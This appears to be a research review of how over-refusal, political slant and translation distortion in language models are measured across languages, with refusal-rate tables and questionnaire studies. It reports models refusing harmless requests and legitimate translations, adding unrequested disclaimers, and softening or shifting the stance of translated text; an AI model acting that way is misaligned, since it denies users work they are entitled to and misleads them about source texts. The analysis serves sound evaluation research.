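# Evaluating over-refusal and political slant in language models across languages

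## What the tests measure and what changes when the text is given

Large language models (LLMs) are programs that generate text, and chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Developers first train a model on a very large collection of writing, then train it again to follow instructions and decline requests that could cause harm. The resulting model may still refuse a harmless request, lean to one political side, or change what a text says while appearing only to pass it on. Researchers have tests for all of these faults, but many of the tests ask a model questions in English and score its replies. It is far from clear how much a court or newsroom that needs a speech translated from Arabic can learn from those scores.

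Over-refusal, which some papers call false refusal or exaggerated safety, means declining a harmless or legitimate request. In an example from *AOR-Bench* (2026), a model refuses to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program, because of the word "kill". Translation is a harder case because the text itself may be hateful or violent even though translating it is legitimate. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts any refusal of a benign task as over-refusal, however sensitive or harmful the content. By that definition, a model over-refuses if it will not translate a hateful leaflet for a prosecutor, although an evaluator who considered only the leaflet and not the task would record the refusal as correct.

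Political slant is a systematic difference in how a model treats political positions, parties or countries. One clumsy answer about one party proves little, so measuring slant requires many answers to see whether they tilt the same way. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) lists five forms of slant: language that dismisses the user's viewpoint, language that amplifies it, political opinions that the model presents as its own, one-sided coverage, and refusals to engage with a political question without a valid reason. Refusals of this last kind are also over-refusals.

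Content distortion is a change in what a text says or conveys when a model translates, summarises or edits it. The model can omit material, add material, soften the text (replace harsh, hateful or accusing words with milder ones) or shift its stance, meaning whether the text is for, against or neutral towards a stated target such as a government or a law. Distortion becomes slant when it affects some sides more than others, for instance if a model softens one party's speeches but not the other's.

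### Refusal rates, paired requests and automatic judges

The simplest measure is the refusal rate, which is the number of refusals divided by the number of responses scored. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as a refusal. A common scheme, from the OR-Bench test set, sorts responses into direct answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals, which offer an alternative without doing what the user asked. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) counts both kinds of refusal. Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmless prompts and refuses 40 directly and 20 indirectly. Its over-refusal rate is 6% if both kinds count and 4% if only direct refusals do. Models also choose their words partly at random, so a model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. A careful test therefore sends each prompt several times and averages the results.

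A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model favours one side, so evaluators use paired requests that differ only in the political side, country or party they concern. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a set of 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. If the model writes three detailed paragraphs defending one position and only a few bullet points for the other, the pair scores low on even-handedness. Comparing the responses with each other spares evaluators from having to write a correct answer, but it also means that two equally evasive responses can match perfectly.

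Thousands of responses are too many for people to read, so most evaluators now use an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores another model's output. The judge receives the response, a set of definitions and an instruction to reply with a label or a number. Small choices in this set-up change the result. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, use three different judges and take the majority label. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) draws two verdicts from a single judge and flags a refusal if either verdict is yes. Flagging on either verdict will catch more refusals but also wrongly flag more responses.

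Evaluators check their judges by measuring how often they agree, and raw agreement can flatter them. If hardly any responses are refusals, two judges that answer "not a refusal" every time will agree almost always without having detected anything. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar{P} - \bar{P}_e}{1 - \bar{P}_e}$$

Here $\bar{P}$ is the average share of judge pairs that agree on an item, and $\bar{P}_e$ is the share expected by chance, given how often the judges use each label. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For example, suppose three judges label 100 responses. All three label 90 responses "answer" and 6 "refusal", and on each of the other 4 only one judge chooses "refusal". Pairs of judges then agree 97% of the time. But 93% of all labels are "answer", so chance would produce about 86% agreement, and kappa is 0.80.

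Even a high kappa shows only that the judges apply a definition similarly. They may still share a mistake or interpret the same word differently. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that one judge sometimes rated a pair of responses even-handed although one of them, while helpful and neutral in tone, had failed to engage with the request.

### Where the standard comes from

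All of these measures are harder to apply when the question is open, such as whether a country should keep or abolish the death penalty. A researcher named Hall says in an article from Stanford's business school that people might agree about the basic facts here and still disagree about which values matter most. An evaluator could define a neutral answer as the midpoint between two parties, the balance of public opinion, or a list of arguments on each side, and the same response would score differently against each. Anthropic concedes that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". OpenAI wrote reference responses to illustrate the objectivity it wanted, and even those did not score zero under its own strict rubric.

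Slant scores are even harder to interpret when the language changes, because the political centre differs between countries. If a model answers differently in Polish and in Swedish, readers cannot tell from the score alone whether it is slanted in one language, slanted in both, or reflecting what speakers of each language tend to argue about.

Translation differs because it is a fixed-source task, in which the user supplies a text and the output must carry it over. The evaluator checks whether some property of the source, above all its claims, force or stance, is the same in the output, and need not decide whether the author is right, fair or moderate. If a speech calls a law theft, a translation that calls it "a controversial measure" is wrong, whatever the evaluator thinks of the law. *Biases in Translation* (Shafiabadi and Yvon, 2026) treats preserving stance as an invariance problem,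 meaning that the stance should stay the same when the language changes.

Developers also have a safety-related reason to treat supplied text differently. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, instructed models to translate, paraphrase or summarise text that the user had directly provided, even where they would ordinarily have to withhold such content. The stated reason was that a translation gives someone who already has the text little new power to do harm, and that many simpler tools could produce one anyway. The model was to output only material from the user's input, without filling in missing parts or refining dangerous details. (A version organised around five values replaced this one in October 2026, as OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains.) This reasoning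 makes a refusal to translate harder to defend than a refusal to write the same words from scratch, so a refusal rate from open questions may be a poor guide to how often a model refuses to translate.

### Scoring a translation

Translation research has its own automatic scores, and two of them dominate. BLEU counts word overlap with a human translation, which researchers call the reference. It takes every single word in the output, then every run of two, three and four words, and works out what share of each also appears in the reference. If those shares are $p_1$ to $p_4$, then

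$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $B$ is a penalty that applies only to outputs shorter than the reference. Evaluators usually multiply the result by 100. COMET is a trained model that predicts human ratings. It typically takes in the source, the output and a reference, and because it learned from ratings that people gave to earlier translations, it can credit a good paraphrase that shares few words with the reference.

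An invented example shows what each measure detects and misses. An opposition politician says of her own country's leaders, in French: « Ce gouvernement de criminels a envoyé nos fils mourir dans une guerre bâtie sur des mensonges. » The reference is a human translation, "This government of criminals sent our sons to die in a war built on lies". Five models then receive the French sentence and an instruction to translate it into English.

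| Output | Text | Measure that registers the fault | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | This criminal government sent our sons to their deaths in a war built on lies. | (no fault) | 51 |
| Refused | I can't help with translating this statement. | Refusal label | 0 |
| With a disclaimer | The faithful text, followed by: Note: this statement contains inflammatory political language. | Disclaimer label | 34 |
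| Softened | This government of amateurs sent our sons to die in a war built on mistakes. | Side-by-side check of force against the source | 72 |
| Stance shifted | Their government of criminals killed our sons in a war built on lies. | Stance label, compared with the source's | 45 |

Four of the five outputs are faulty, but the refusal rate is 20% because it counts only the second. A disclaimer (a warning or comment that the model adds to a task it has otherwise carried out) needs its own label. Wuhrmann and colleagues define one for their judges, along with labels for moralising commentary and for output that omits or softens explicit detail.

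The BLEU column is the odd one. The softened version beats the faithful version by a wide margin, because it keeps 13 of the reference's 15 words in their original order, while the faithful version rephrases. The two words it changes happen to carry the accusation: criminals have become amateurs and lies have become mistakes. Meanwhile the complete translation with a note attached scores below the one that blames a different government. (BLEU works better over a whole set of sentences than over one, and these figures ignore punctuation. Longer texts would smooth out some of the oddity, though they would also dilute two altered words still further.)

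COMET would probably score the faithful version higher, but the gap might be small, since the softened sentence is fluent and gets most of the meaning right. Shafiabadi and Yvon describe both scores as favouring surface similarity and adequacy, which is roughly how much of the source's meaning gets across. According to *Contextual effects of sentiment deployment in human and machine translation* (2025), similarity measures can also miss a subtler change, in which a word's range of meaning widens or narrows in translation.

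The softened and shifted outputs need different checks. The softened sentence still opposes the government, so its stance label would be the same. Measuring anger wouldn't detect the problem in the shifted sentence, which keeps every harsh word but now accuses somebody else's leaders. A judge that reads only the English can't catch either fault, because a politician could plausibly say both sentences, so a person or model must compare them with the French. *Stance Drift* (2026) argues on similar grounds for testing whether models preserve intended positions, alongside the usual tests of accuracy.

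Fidelity is still hard to score, because French and English words rarely match exactly in force. Two competent translators could disagree over whether "crooks" is milder than "criminels". People also dispute whether fidelity is always the right aim, a question that *ETHICA-MT* (Asscher, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) takes up. A single sentence cannot reveal slant, so a test needs many texts from each side. The comparison works as it does for paired requests, except that each output can also be checked against an original. *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs* (Lerner and Yvon, 2025) builds such a test from speeches in the European Parliament and treats unequal translation quality between parties as a form of political bias.

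### Who relies on the translations

The Swiss Federal Supreme Court already uses models for tentative translations between its official languages, and its criminal cases describe violence in detail. Newsrooms are also giving models more of their routine work. *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (Kahn, 2026) describes publishers in four countries that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. If a model drops an accusation when translating a foreign politician's quotation, an editor who does not read the source language is unlikely to notice.

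Refusals can keep content moderators from finding abusive posts. One way to find these posts in many languages is to translate posts and run a toxicity detector on the translations. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) points out that the detector covers less when the model refuses to translate toxic posts.

Researchers face a similar problem when they translate labelled data into languages that have little of their own. *Semantic Label Drift in Cross-Cultural Translation* (2026) examines whether the labels still fit after translation. A sentence that annotators labelled hostile may become a mild complaint in the new language but keep its label. Researchers who drop refused texts, as *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* does to avoid biasing its results, are left with less of the offensive material in their sample.

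All these users need to know whether a model will translate a political or violent text in full, in the languages they work in and equally well for every side. Most tests of over-refusal and political slant use questions that come without a source text. How far do their results hold when the model only has to translate someone else's words?

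## Over-refusal tests built from harmless prompts

The best-known tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that sound dangerous. Röttger and colleagues established this approach with XSTest (2024), writing 250 safe prompts by hand. The prompts fall into ten types, each based on a different way that harmless wording can resemble a harmful request. Some use a word with two meanings, such as "kill" in a question about killing a Python process. Others contain a violent figure of speech, ask what an unpleasant term means, or concern an atrocity covered in history books. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts that use similar wording for a harmful purpose, so a question about killing a process might have a counterpart about killing a person.

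Writing prompts by hand is slow, and developers can soon train a model to pass 250 of them. Cui and colleagues automated the work in OR-Bench (2025). A language model writes openly harmful requests in ten categories and rewrites each one as several requests that only sound harmful. Other models then discard any rewrites that are still unsafe. The resulting set has about 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000. Cui and colleagues added 600 toxic prompts as a check and tested 32 models.

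Both sets need their unsafe half because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, came across something close to this when they tested Apertus-v1.5-8B, a small Swiss model, in 60 languages. In Hausa it refused none of the harmless prompts. It also gave unsafe answers to 11.1% of the harmful ones, compared with 0.3% in English. Without the harmful prompts, a model that often fails to notice danger in Hausa would have looked ideal. (Some output in such languages is neither a refusal nor an answer, a complication for a later section.)

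### The trouble with "hard" prompts

Cui and colleagues chose their hard subset by sending candidate prompts to existing models and keeping those that several models refused. Scores on the subset therefore depend on which models were available then. A later model trained on different data may be oversensitive to topics the subset misses, in which case its score will understate how often it over-refuses.

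Selecting prompts that models refuse also increases the share of labelling mistakes. Suppose, hypothetically, that 2% of 80,000 prompts labelled harmless are really harmful. If models refuse 90% of those and 3% of the rest, they refuse 1,440 harmful prompts and 2,352 harmless ones, so 38% of the refused prompts carry the wrong label. When Neuwinger and colleagues had a judge model reread OR-Bench prompts, it classed about 20% of them as harmful. If the judge was right, a well-behaved model should refuse about a fifth of the set rather than none of it.

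### Where recent models stand

Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, refused 38% of XSTest's safe prompts outright when run with its default instructions. Large models had mostly stopped doing this by 2025, when Cohere published *Command A*, its technical report on a business model that supports 23 languages. Cohere measured refusal rates of 5.6% for GPT-4o, 3.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1.2% for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.4% for Qwen 2.5 72B, which refused one of the 250 prompts. XSTest can no longer rank the better models, and Cohere calls it saturated.

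Cohere therefore added an internal set, collected by red-teaming one of its earlier models, which means deliberately probing it for failures. Command A refused 7.1% of these prompts, compared with 1.1% of those in XSTest. Google's small Gemma 2 9B refused 24.1% of the internal set and 6.8% of XSTest. The earlier Cohere model refused only 5.3% of the internal set, so a model doesn't always do worst on a set built from its own failures.

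Neuwinger and colleagues published the newest figures in October 2026. They tested only models whose weights anyone can download, so the figures exclude the strongest closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Averaged over 60 languages, Google's Gemma 4 31B refused 3.2% of harmless prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B refused 3.5% and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%. Over-refusal therefore persists, even if XSTest no longer detects much of it.

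Refusal rates depend about as much on the prompts as on the model, so they are hard to interpret without knowing the prompt set. Qwen3.5-27B's refusal rate rose from 3.5% on one set of harmless prompts to 17.0% on a set derived from a different source. It reached 31.1% when the researchers wrapped harmless requests in the kind of text people use to trick models into misbehaving. Olmo 3 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 52.5% of OR-Bench prompts but 10.3% of the English prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues wrote.

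### Making the tests multilingual

Evaluators can build an over-refusal test in several languages by writing new prompts in each language or translating an existing set. New prompts sound natural but differ between languages, which makes refusal rates harder to compare. Translated prompts are more similar across languages but may sound foreign.

*Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces MORBench, a set of 8,400 new prompts in English, Chinese, French, Italian, German, Spanish and Japanese. Pan and colleagues adapted OR-Bench's method and had the model Mixtral write harmful requests separately in each language, then rewrite them. One example in the rewriting instructions turns a question about breaking into a house into a plea from somebody who has lost their own keys. They also added categories for malware and politics. In one political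 prompt, the user wants a picture that mocks a well-known politician while respecting the politician's rights. Llama 2 7B and a DeepSeek model both refused on ethical grounds.

The unusual part of MORBench is how the researchers find prompts near the refusal boundary, where a model is close to refusing. As a model reads a prompt, it converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, called its internal representation. Pan and colleagues collect 120 harmless prompts in each language that several models refuse, along with a set of harmful prompts, and compress all the representations to fewer dimensions. They subtract the average harmful point, $h$, from the average refused-but-harmless point, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $v$. A candidate prompt whose compressed representation is $x$ then gets the score

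$$s(x) = \frac{(x - h) \cdot v}{\lVert x - h \rVert}$$

A score of 1 means the candidate lies in exactly the same direction from the harmful prompts as the harmless prompts that models refuse. The researchers keep the 100 best-scoring prompts for each category in each language. The method takes little compute because the model reads each prompt once and doesn't have to write an answer for a judge to label. But the score doesn't measure distance, so a prompt could lie in the right direction and still be well inside the region of safe prompts.

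In English, the selection raised refusal rates sharply for one family of models and hardly at all for others. Llama 2 7B refused 6% of the prompts in the unselected pool and 61% of those in MORBench, while DeepSeek-R1 8B's rate rose only from 1.6% to 2.1%. Models from both families helped pick the 120 reference prompts, so taking part in the selection doesn't by itself explain the difference, but Llama 2 may have supplied more of the refusals.

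Rates in the other languages were much lower. Llama 2 7B refused 16% of the Japanese prompts, 8% of the French, 6% of the Chinese and 1% of the Italian. Mixtral may have written tamer prompts in Italian, so the sixtyfold gap between English and Italian may overstate the difference in the model's strictness. Mixtral's Japanese prompts varied so little at first that the researchers had to run several rounds. Refusal rates also vary widely between categories, often by as much as the average rate.

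To test Command A for over-refusal in other languages, Cohere translated its English over-refusal prompts. Annotators who spoke each language then corrected the translations and added more natural prompts through red-teaming. In Japanese, Chinese, German, Korean and Arabic, Cohere found that no competing model was both safer and less prone to over-refusal than Command A. This result compares models within each language, so it doesn't show whether Command A itself is stricter in Arabic than in German.

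### Matched prompts in 60 languages

Neuwinger and colleagues control the wording more tightly than either of these projects. They start with 200 harmful English prompts from HarmBench, an existing collection. A model replaces the phrases that make each prompt harmful with labelled gaps, translates the remaining text, and fills the gaps in the new language. In an invented example, "How do I hide [weapon] in my luggage?" becomes harmful if the model fills the gap with a weapon and harmless if it uses a birthday present. The researchers call the two versions a minimal pair.

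Judge models then check the results. The over-refusal rate excludes prompts that have a legitimate purpose but would draw out dangerous details if answered fully, because a partial answer would be best and a refusal isn't clearly wrong. That leaves 29,598 harmless prompts, or about 490 per language. The table gives the percentage of these that each of six models refused in seven of the 60 languages.

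| Prompt language | Llama 3.3 70B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.5 27B | Apertus 70B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.7 | 11.7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 15.2 | 36.3 |
| Chinese | 2.3 | 13.1 | 1.2 | 8.8 | 5.1 | 37.3 |
| Czech | 6.3 | 3.1 | 1.3 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 33.2 |
| Dutch | 27.8 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 6.4 | 31.9 |
| French | 9.6 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 4.1 | 11.8 | 33.8 |
| Hungarian | 8.6 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 2.2 | 35.5 |
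| Yoruba | 0.3 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 27.5 |

No language has consistently high or low refusal rates across models. Llama refuses almost none of the harmless prompts in English but more than a quarter in Dutch, while Olmo refuses 11.7% in English and 3.9% in Dutch. Someone who chose between them using only English results to avoid needless refusals would therefore pick Llama, even though it refuses far more often than Olmo in Dutch.

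The researchers repeated the test in 44 languages with 500 harmful prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix. Llama's pattern became more extreme. It refused 1.3% of the harmless versions in English, 46.8% in Hungarian and 50.2% in Dutch. Olmo's gap between Chinese and Czech shrank from 13.1% against 3.1% in the table to 9.2% against 5.1%. The Dutch result for Llama therefore looks reliable, while smaller gaps of a few percentage points could easily change with another batch of prompts.

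Some of the prompts labelled harmless may also not be harmless. Safety specialists who spoke the languages made 300 judgements of these prompts and agreed with the label in only 65%. In 19% they called the prompt harmful, and in the rest they were unsure or skipped it. Counting harmful and harmless prompts together, raters accepted 79 of 80 labels in each of English and German, but only 24 of 40 in Croatian. With one or two raters per language, it is hard to know whether the Croatian prompts were worse or the Croatian rater was stricter.

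The true over-refusal rates are therefore probably lower than the published ones. But problems with the prompts don't explain Llama's behaviour in Dutch, because all the models received the same Dutch prompts, and Gemma and Olmo refused fewer than 4% of them.

### What multilingual safety training did

Neuwinger and colleagues made their prompts partly to train models, so they could also see how training changes refusal rates. They trained several smaller models in two stages. The first stage used example answers in 44 languages, some refusing harmful requests and some helping with harmless ones. The second used pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, drawn mostly from the model's own output. The next table shows the percentage of harmless HarmBench-derived prompts that three of the models refused at each stage.

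| Model | Tested in | Before | After example answers | After paired answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | English | 10.3 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | All 60 languages | 2.7 | 28.4 | 19.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | English | 6.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | All 60 languages | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Apertus 8B | English | 20.8 | 10.2 | 6.2 |
| Apertus 8B | All 60 languages | 10.3 | 13.4 | 6.3 |

Olmo's average refusal rate across the languages rose tenfold in the first stage while its English rate did not change, so a developer who checked only English would have missed the increase. The second stage lowered the average, but it remained well above its starting point. Apertus ended with fewer refusals than it started with, both in English and across the languages. The rate for its successor, Apertus v1.5, fell at both stages, from 23.2% to 13.5% and then to 6.0%.

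In exchange, the models became much safer. The average rate of unsafe answers to harmful prompts across the languages fell from 21.5% to 2.9% for Olmo, from 15.9% to 2.0% for Llama and from 10.3% to 1.4% for Apertus. Safety improved almost as much in languages absent from the training data. However, the models got worse at some other tasks. After the first stage, Llama's score on a school mathematics test dropped from 84.0% to 67.9%.

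The training pairs help explain the fall in over-refusal during the second stage. For Apertus, 53,184 of the 58,272 pairs concerned harmless prompts, and in each of those the researchers marked a helpful answer as better than a refusal. Cohere similarly found while training Command A that paired answers were crucial for stopping the model from refusing too much, although example answers were the more efficient way to make it safe. The choice of prompts alone seems to reduce over-refusal less. When Pan and colleagues trained Llama 2 on prompts from near the refusal boundary, its over-refusal rate on MORBench fell only from 32.6% to 31.8%.

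Neuwinger and colleagues also had a second judge relabel a sample of answers from Llama and Apertus. When they counted only outright refusals, most of the over-refusal that the first stage had introduced disappeared, because the models were mostly hedging or helping in part. Such answers may be tolerable from a chat assistant, but a partial translation is seldom useful.

### Why the rates differ between languages

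Pan and colleagues suggest that uneven safety data causes over-refusal, because a model trained on few harmful requests in a language becomes overcautious in it. They did not test this, and their results fit it poorly. They point out that Llama 2 refused more in Japanese and Chinese than in Italian and French, but two of its three sizes refused slightly more often in French than in Chinese. The English results fit even worse. English made up about 90% of Llama 2's training text, yet Llama 2 refused far more often in English than in any other language tested.

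The template results suggest the same thing. Safety data in Yoruba must be scarce, yet five of the six models in the first table refused 5.5% or less of the Yoruba prompts. Scarce safety data seems at least as likely to make a model refuse too little as too much.

The mix of safety examples in each language may still explain why Llama refuses more harmless requests in Dutch than in English. Cohere describes two kinds of safety example: refusals of harmful requests, and helpful answers to harmless requests with similar wording, which keep the model from refusing everything that sounds alarming. If a developer supplies most of the second kind in English, and refusals spread to other languages more easily than the exceptions do, the model will refuse more harmless requests in Dutch. This is a guess, and testing it would mean varying the two kinds of example separately in each language. There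 is some evidence that refusal training spreads unevenly. According to Neuwinger and colleagues, RefusEU, a 2026 study by Krasnodebska and colleagues, found that refusal training in English alone carries over better to some languages than to others.

The other proposed explanation is that models distinguish harmful from harmless requests less accurately outside English. If this were the only cause, a model that refused more harmless prompts in a language should also give unsafe answers to more harmful ones. But Llama refuses 27.8% of harmless prompts in Dutch and 0.7% in English, while it gives unsafe answers to 0.4% of harmful prompts in Dutch and 8.0% in English.

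Psychologists face a similar puzzle when they want to know whether a witness who identifies many suspects has a good memory or is just quick to point. Signal detection theory gives them a way to tell the two apart, and it works here too. Let $u$ be the share of harmful prompts that get an unsafe answer and $r$ the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. The separation between the two kinds of prompt is then

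$$d = z(1 - u) + z(1 - r)$$

where $z$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so that $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.977) \approx 2$. A higher $d$ means that the model distinguishes harmful from harmless better, however cautious it is overall. Applying the formula to the published rates gives the following.

| Model | Prompt language | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts (%) | Refusals of harmless prompts (%) | Separation $d$ |
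|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | English | 8.0 | 0.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Chinese | 5.0 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Czech | 1.7 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dutch | 0.4 | 27.8 | 3.2 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | English | 0.2 | 11.7 | 4.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Chinese | 3.0 | 13.1 | 3.0 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Czech | 11.5 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Dutch | 6.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Both models separate the prompts best in English, so there is something to the explanation. But it can't account for the gap between Olmo's refusal rates in Chinese and Czech, because the separation is almost the same in the two languages. Olmo is simply quicker to refuse in Chinese, whether or not the request is harmful. Most of Llama's Dutch problem also seems to be excess caution, on top of somewhat weaker separation. (The calculation is rough. It treats an incoherent reply to a harmful prompt as a success, and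 every row goes back to the same 200 original prompts.)

### Requests for answers and texts to translate

In nearly all of these prompts, the user asks the model to produce its own content, such as an explanation, a plan or a joke. A text that needs translating, such as a defendant's written threat to a witness, often belongs with the harmful half of the test. XSTest and OR-Bench test how a model handles innocent sentences that sound violent, so an evaluator learns very little from them about how it handles violent sentences that somebody has a good reason to translate.

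Neuwinger and colleagues ran into this difficulty while making their own test. They replaced harmful phrases with gaps before translating, partly because a model with strong safety training is likely to refuse a direct request to translate a harmful prompt. Their over-refusal rates would not count such refusals, even when the translation had a legitimate purpose, because the rates cover only prompts that are harmless as written.

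The language comparisons are also hard to transfer because the instruction, subject matter and expected answer in these sets are all in one language. If a newsroom asked Llama in English to translate a Dutch speech into French, the first table doesn't show whether the model would behave as it does in English, Dutch or French. Finding out would require a test that supplies the text to be translated, as TF-RefusalBench does, and that varies the source, target and prompt languages one at a time.

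## Political questionnaires put to models in different languages

Refusal rates don't show which way a model leans when it does answer a political question. To find out, researchers often give the model a questionnaire written for people. Many use the Political Compass, an online test that places respondents on two axes. The economic axis runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right), and the social axis from −10 (libertarian) to 10 (authoritarian).

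### From answers to a position on the map

The test has 62 statements. According to the first, economic globalisation should "primarily serve humanity" rather than transnational corporations if it is inevitable. The model has to choose "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", and each answer carries a weight. In the scheme reproduced by Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, strongly disagreeing with this statement adds 7 points to the economic total, disagreeing adds 5, agreeing adds nothing and strongly agreeing subtracts 2. Eighteen statements count towards the economic total, 43 towards the social total and one towards neither. If the totals are $T_E$ and $T_S$, the model's coordinates are

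$$E = \frac{T_E}{8} + 0.38 \qquad S = \frac{T_S}{19.5} + 2.41$$

A model that changes its answer on globalisation from "agree" to "disagree" therefore moves about 0.6 units to the right.

Agreement is the authoritarian answer to 31 of the 43 social statements. A program that gave the same answer to everything, without reading any of it, would therefore still come out with a political position. Adding up the weights puts it here:

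| Answer to all 62 statements | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly disagree | 0.0 | −4.4 |
| Disagree | −0.2 | −2.4 |
| Agree | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Strongly agree | 0.0 | 4.4 |

Random answers average out near zero on both axes, although a single random run would typically land about two units from the centre.

These figures matter for comparing languages because a model may agree more readily in one language than in another for reasons that have little to do with politics. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (2026) points out a related weakness of yes-or-no questions, which is that the meaning of "yes" depends on the language and the form of the question. Someone who opposes a law would answer "Do you not support this law?" with "no" in English but usually with "yes" in Japanese.

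### Comparing a model with real populations

Opinion surveys are an alternative to the map. In 2023 Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 1,498 questions that Pew Research had put to Americans. They compared the probability a model assigned to each answer option with the share of people who had chosen it. If 70% of respondents favour a law and the model gives that answer a probability of 95%, its most likely answer matches the majority's, but its answers vary much less than the public's.

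Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the method to other countries with the GlobalOpinionQA question set. They also put machine-translated questions to a model in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Its answers did not necessarily become most similar to those of people who speak the language used. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) contains a similar case. The mean squared difference between a Llama model's answers and those of Czech respondents was 0.110 whether the model answered in English or Czech. Its Czech answers were closer to those of British respondents, with a difference of 0.071.

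Researchers can avoid machine translation by using surveys that already exist in many languages. According to *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025), the latest World Values Survey covers 66 countries and regions, with more than 1,000 respondents in each country and over 50 translations. Comparing a model's answers with those of real people gives a result that is easier to interpret than a position on a map of political views. But it makes the population's opinion the standard, which doesn't suit users who want a balanced answer.

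### How much the language changes the answers

Helwe, Balalau and Ceolin (2025), in *Navigating the Political Compass*, reported one of the largest language effects. They gave the Political Compass to 15 models in the 33 official languages of the world's 50 most populous countries. They also gave it in English with an assigned nationality, with prompts that began with phrases such as "As a French citizen". For each model, they measured how far the individual positions lay from the average position. The distance averaged 1.24 units across nationalities and 3.15 across languages, so changing the language had a much larger effect than assigning a nationality.

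Some of that effect is probably not political. No model completed the test in more than 28 of the 33 languages, and Mistral 7B completed it in only 14. In Thai, every model answered "strongly disagree" throughout, which scores as firmly libertarian under the weights above. The questionnaires were translated with Google Translate, so translation errors may have contributed. The average position was also nearer the centre across languages (−1.2 economic, −1.9 social) than across nationalities in English (−3.1 and −3.2). Models that understood the statements less well would also score nearer the centre, because random answers average out there. Random answers alone would not produce a spread of 3.15 units, but consistent answers in some languages combined with random or uniform ones in others could.

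In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) gave seven open models the test's official translations in 14 languages. They worded the instruction in 11 ways, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition", but left the political statements unchanged. Of the 91 possible language pairs, the number with significantly different positions on the social axis ranged from 16 for Qwen3 8B to 53 for Aya Expanse 32B. Larger models moved towards the libertarian left in most languages. Their positions in English were among the most extreme, while those in Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian often stayed nearer the centre or moved the other way.

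The larger models may have understood the well-supported languages better. A small model that answers almost at random would score near the centre in every language, so few pairs of languages would differ. But the Aya models' positions within each language hardly changed from one instruction to the next, and random answers would have scattered much more. Several models also often failed to give a usable answer in Persian. If the scorer leaves such an answer out, it adds zero to the score, just as "agree" does, which could have pushed the Persian scores towards the authoritarian side. This doesn't explain the Turkish or Slovenian scores, because few answers were missing in those languages.

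By contrast, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, found no significant difference in overall stance between English and German, French, Spanish or Italian across six models. They used 239 statements from European voting advice applications, websites that match voters with parties. Answers differed somewhat more on individual topics, with those in German, Spanish and Italian favouring environmental protection more strongly than those in English.

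A model could give similar answers in different languages even if it had learned a separate political leaning in each. To test this, Weeber and colleagues trained two of the models, Phi-3.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B, to take more left-wing or more right-wing positions. Each training set had 20,000 examples, all drawn from English-language party manifestos. If the leanings were separate, only the English answers should have changed. Instead, the answers shifted by similar amounts in all five languages. The only significant difference between languages was on welfare spending, in the Llama model trained towards the right. Shifts to the right were larger because the models had started on the left. Training in English therefore seems to affect political answers in closely related languages, but the experiment does not show how the effect spreads or whether it would reach Turkish or Thai.

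Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, found evidence for both views. They put 24 questions from the European Values Study to the seven most consistent of more than 30 models, in eight languages. The translations were written by people and had been used in real surveys. They tried every order of the five answer options, two ways of labelling them and three ways of ending the prompt, which made 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. All seven models rejected, in every language, giving men priority over women for jobs. But when asked whether work should come before spare time, Llama 3.1 70B mostly agreed in two languages, gave a neutral answer in three and disagreed in three.

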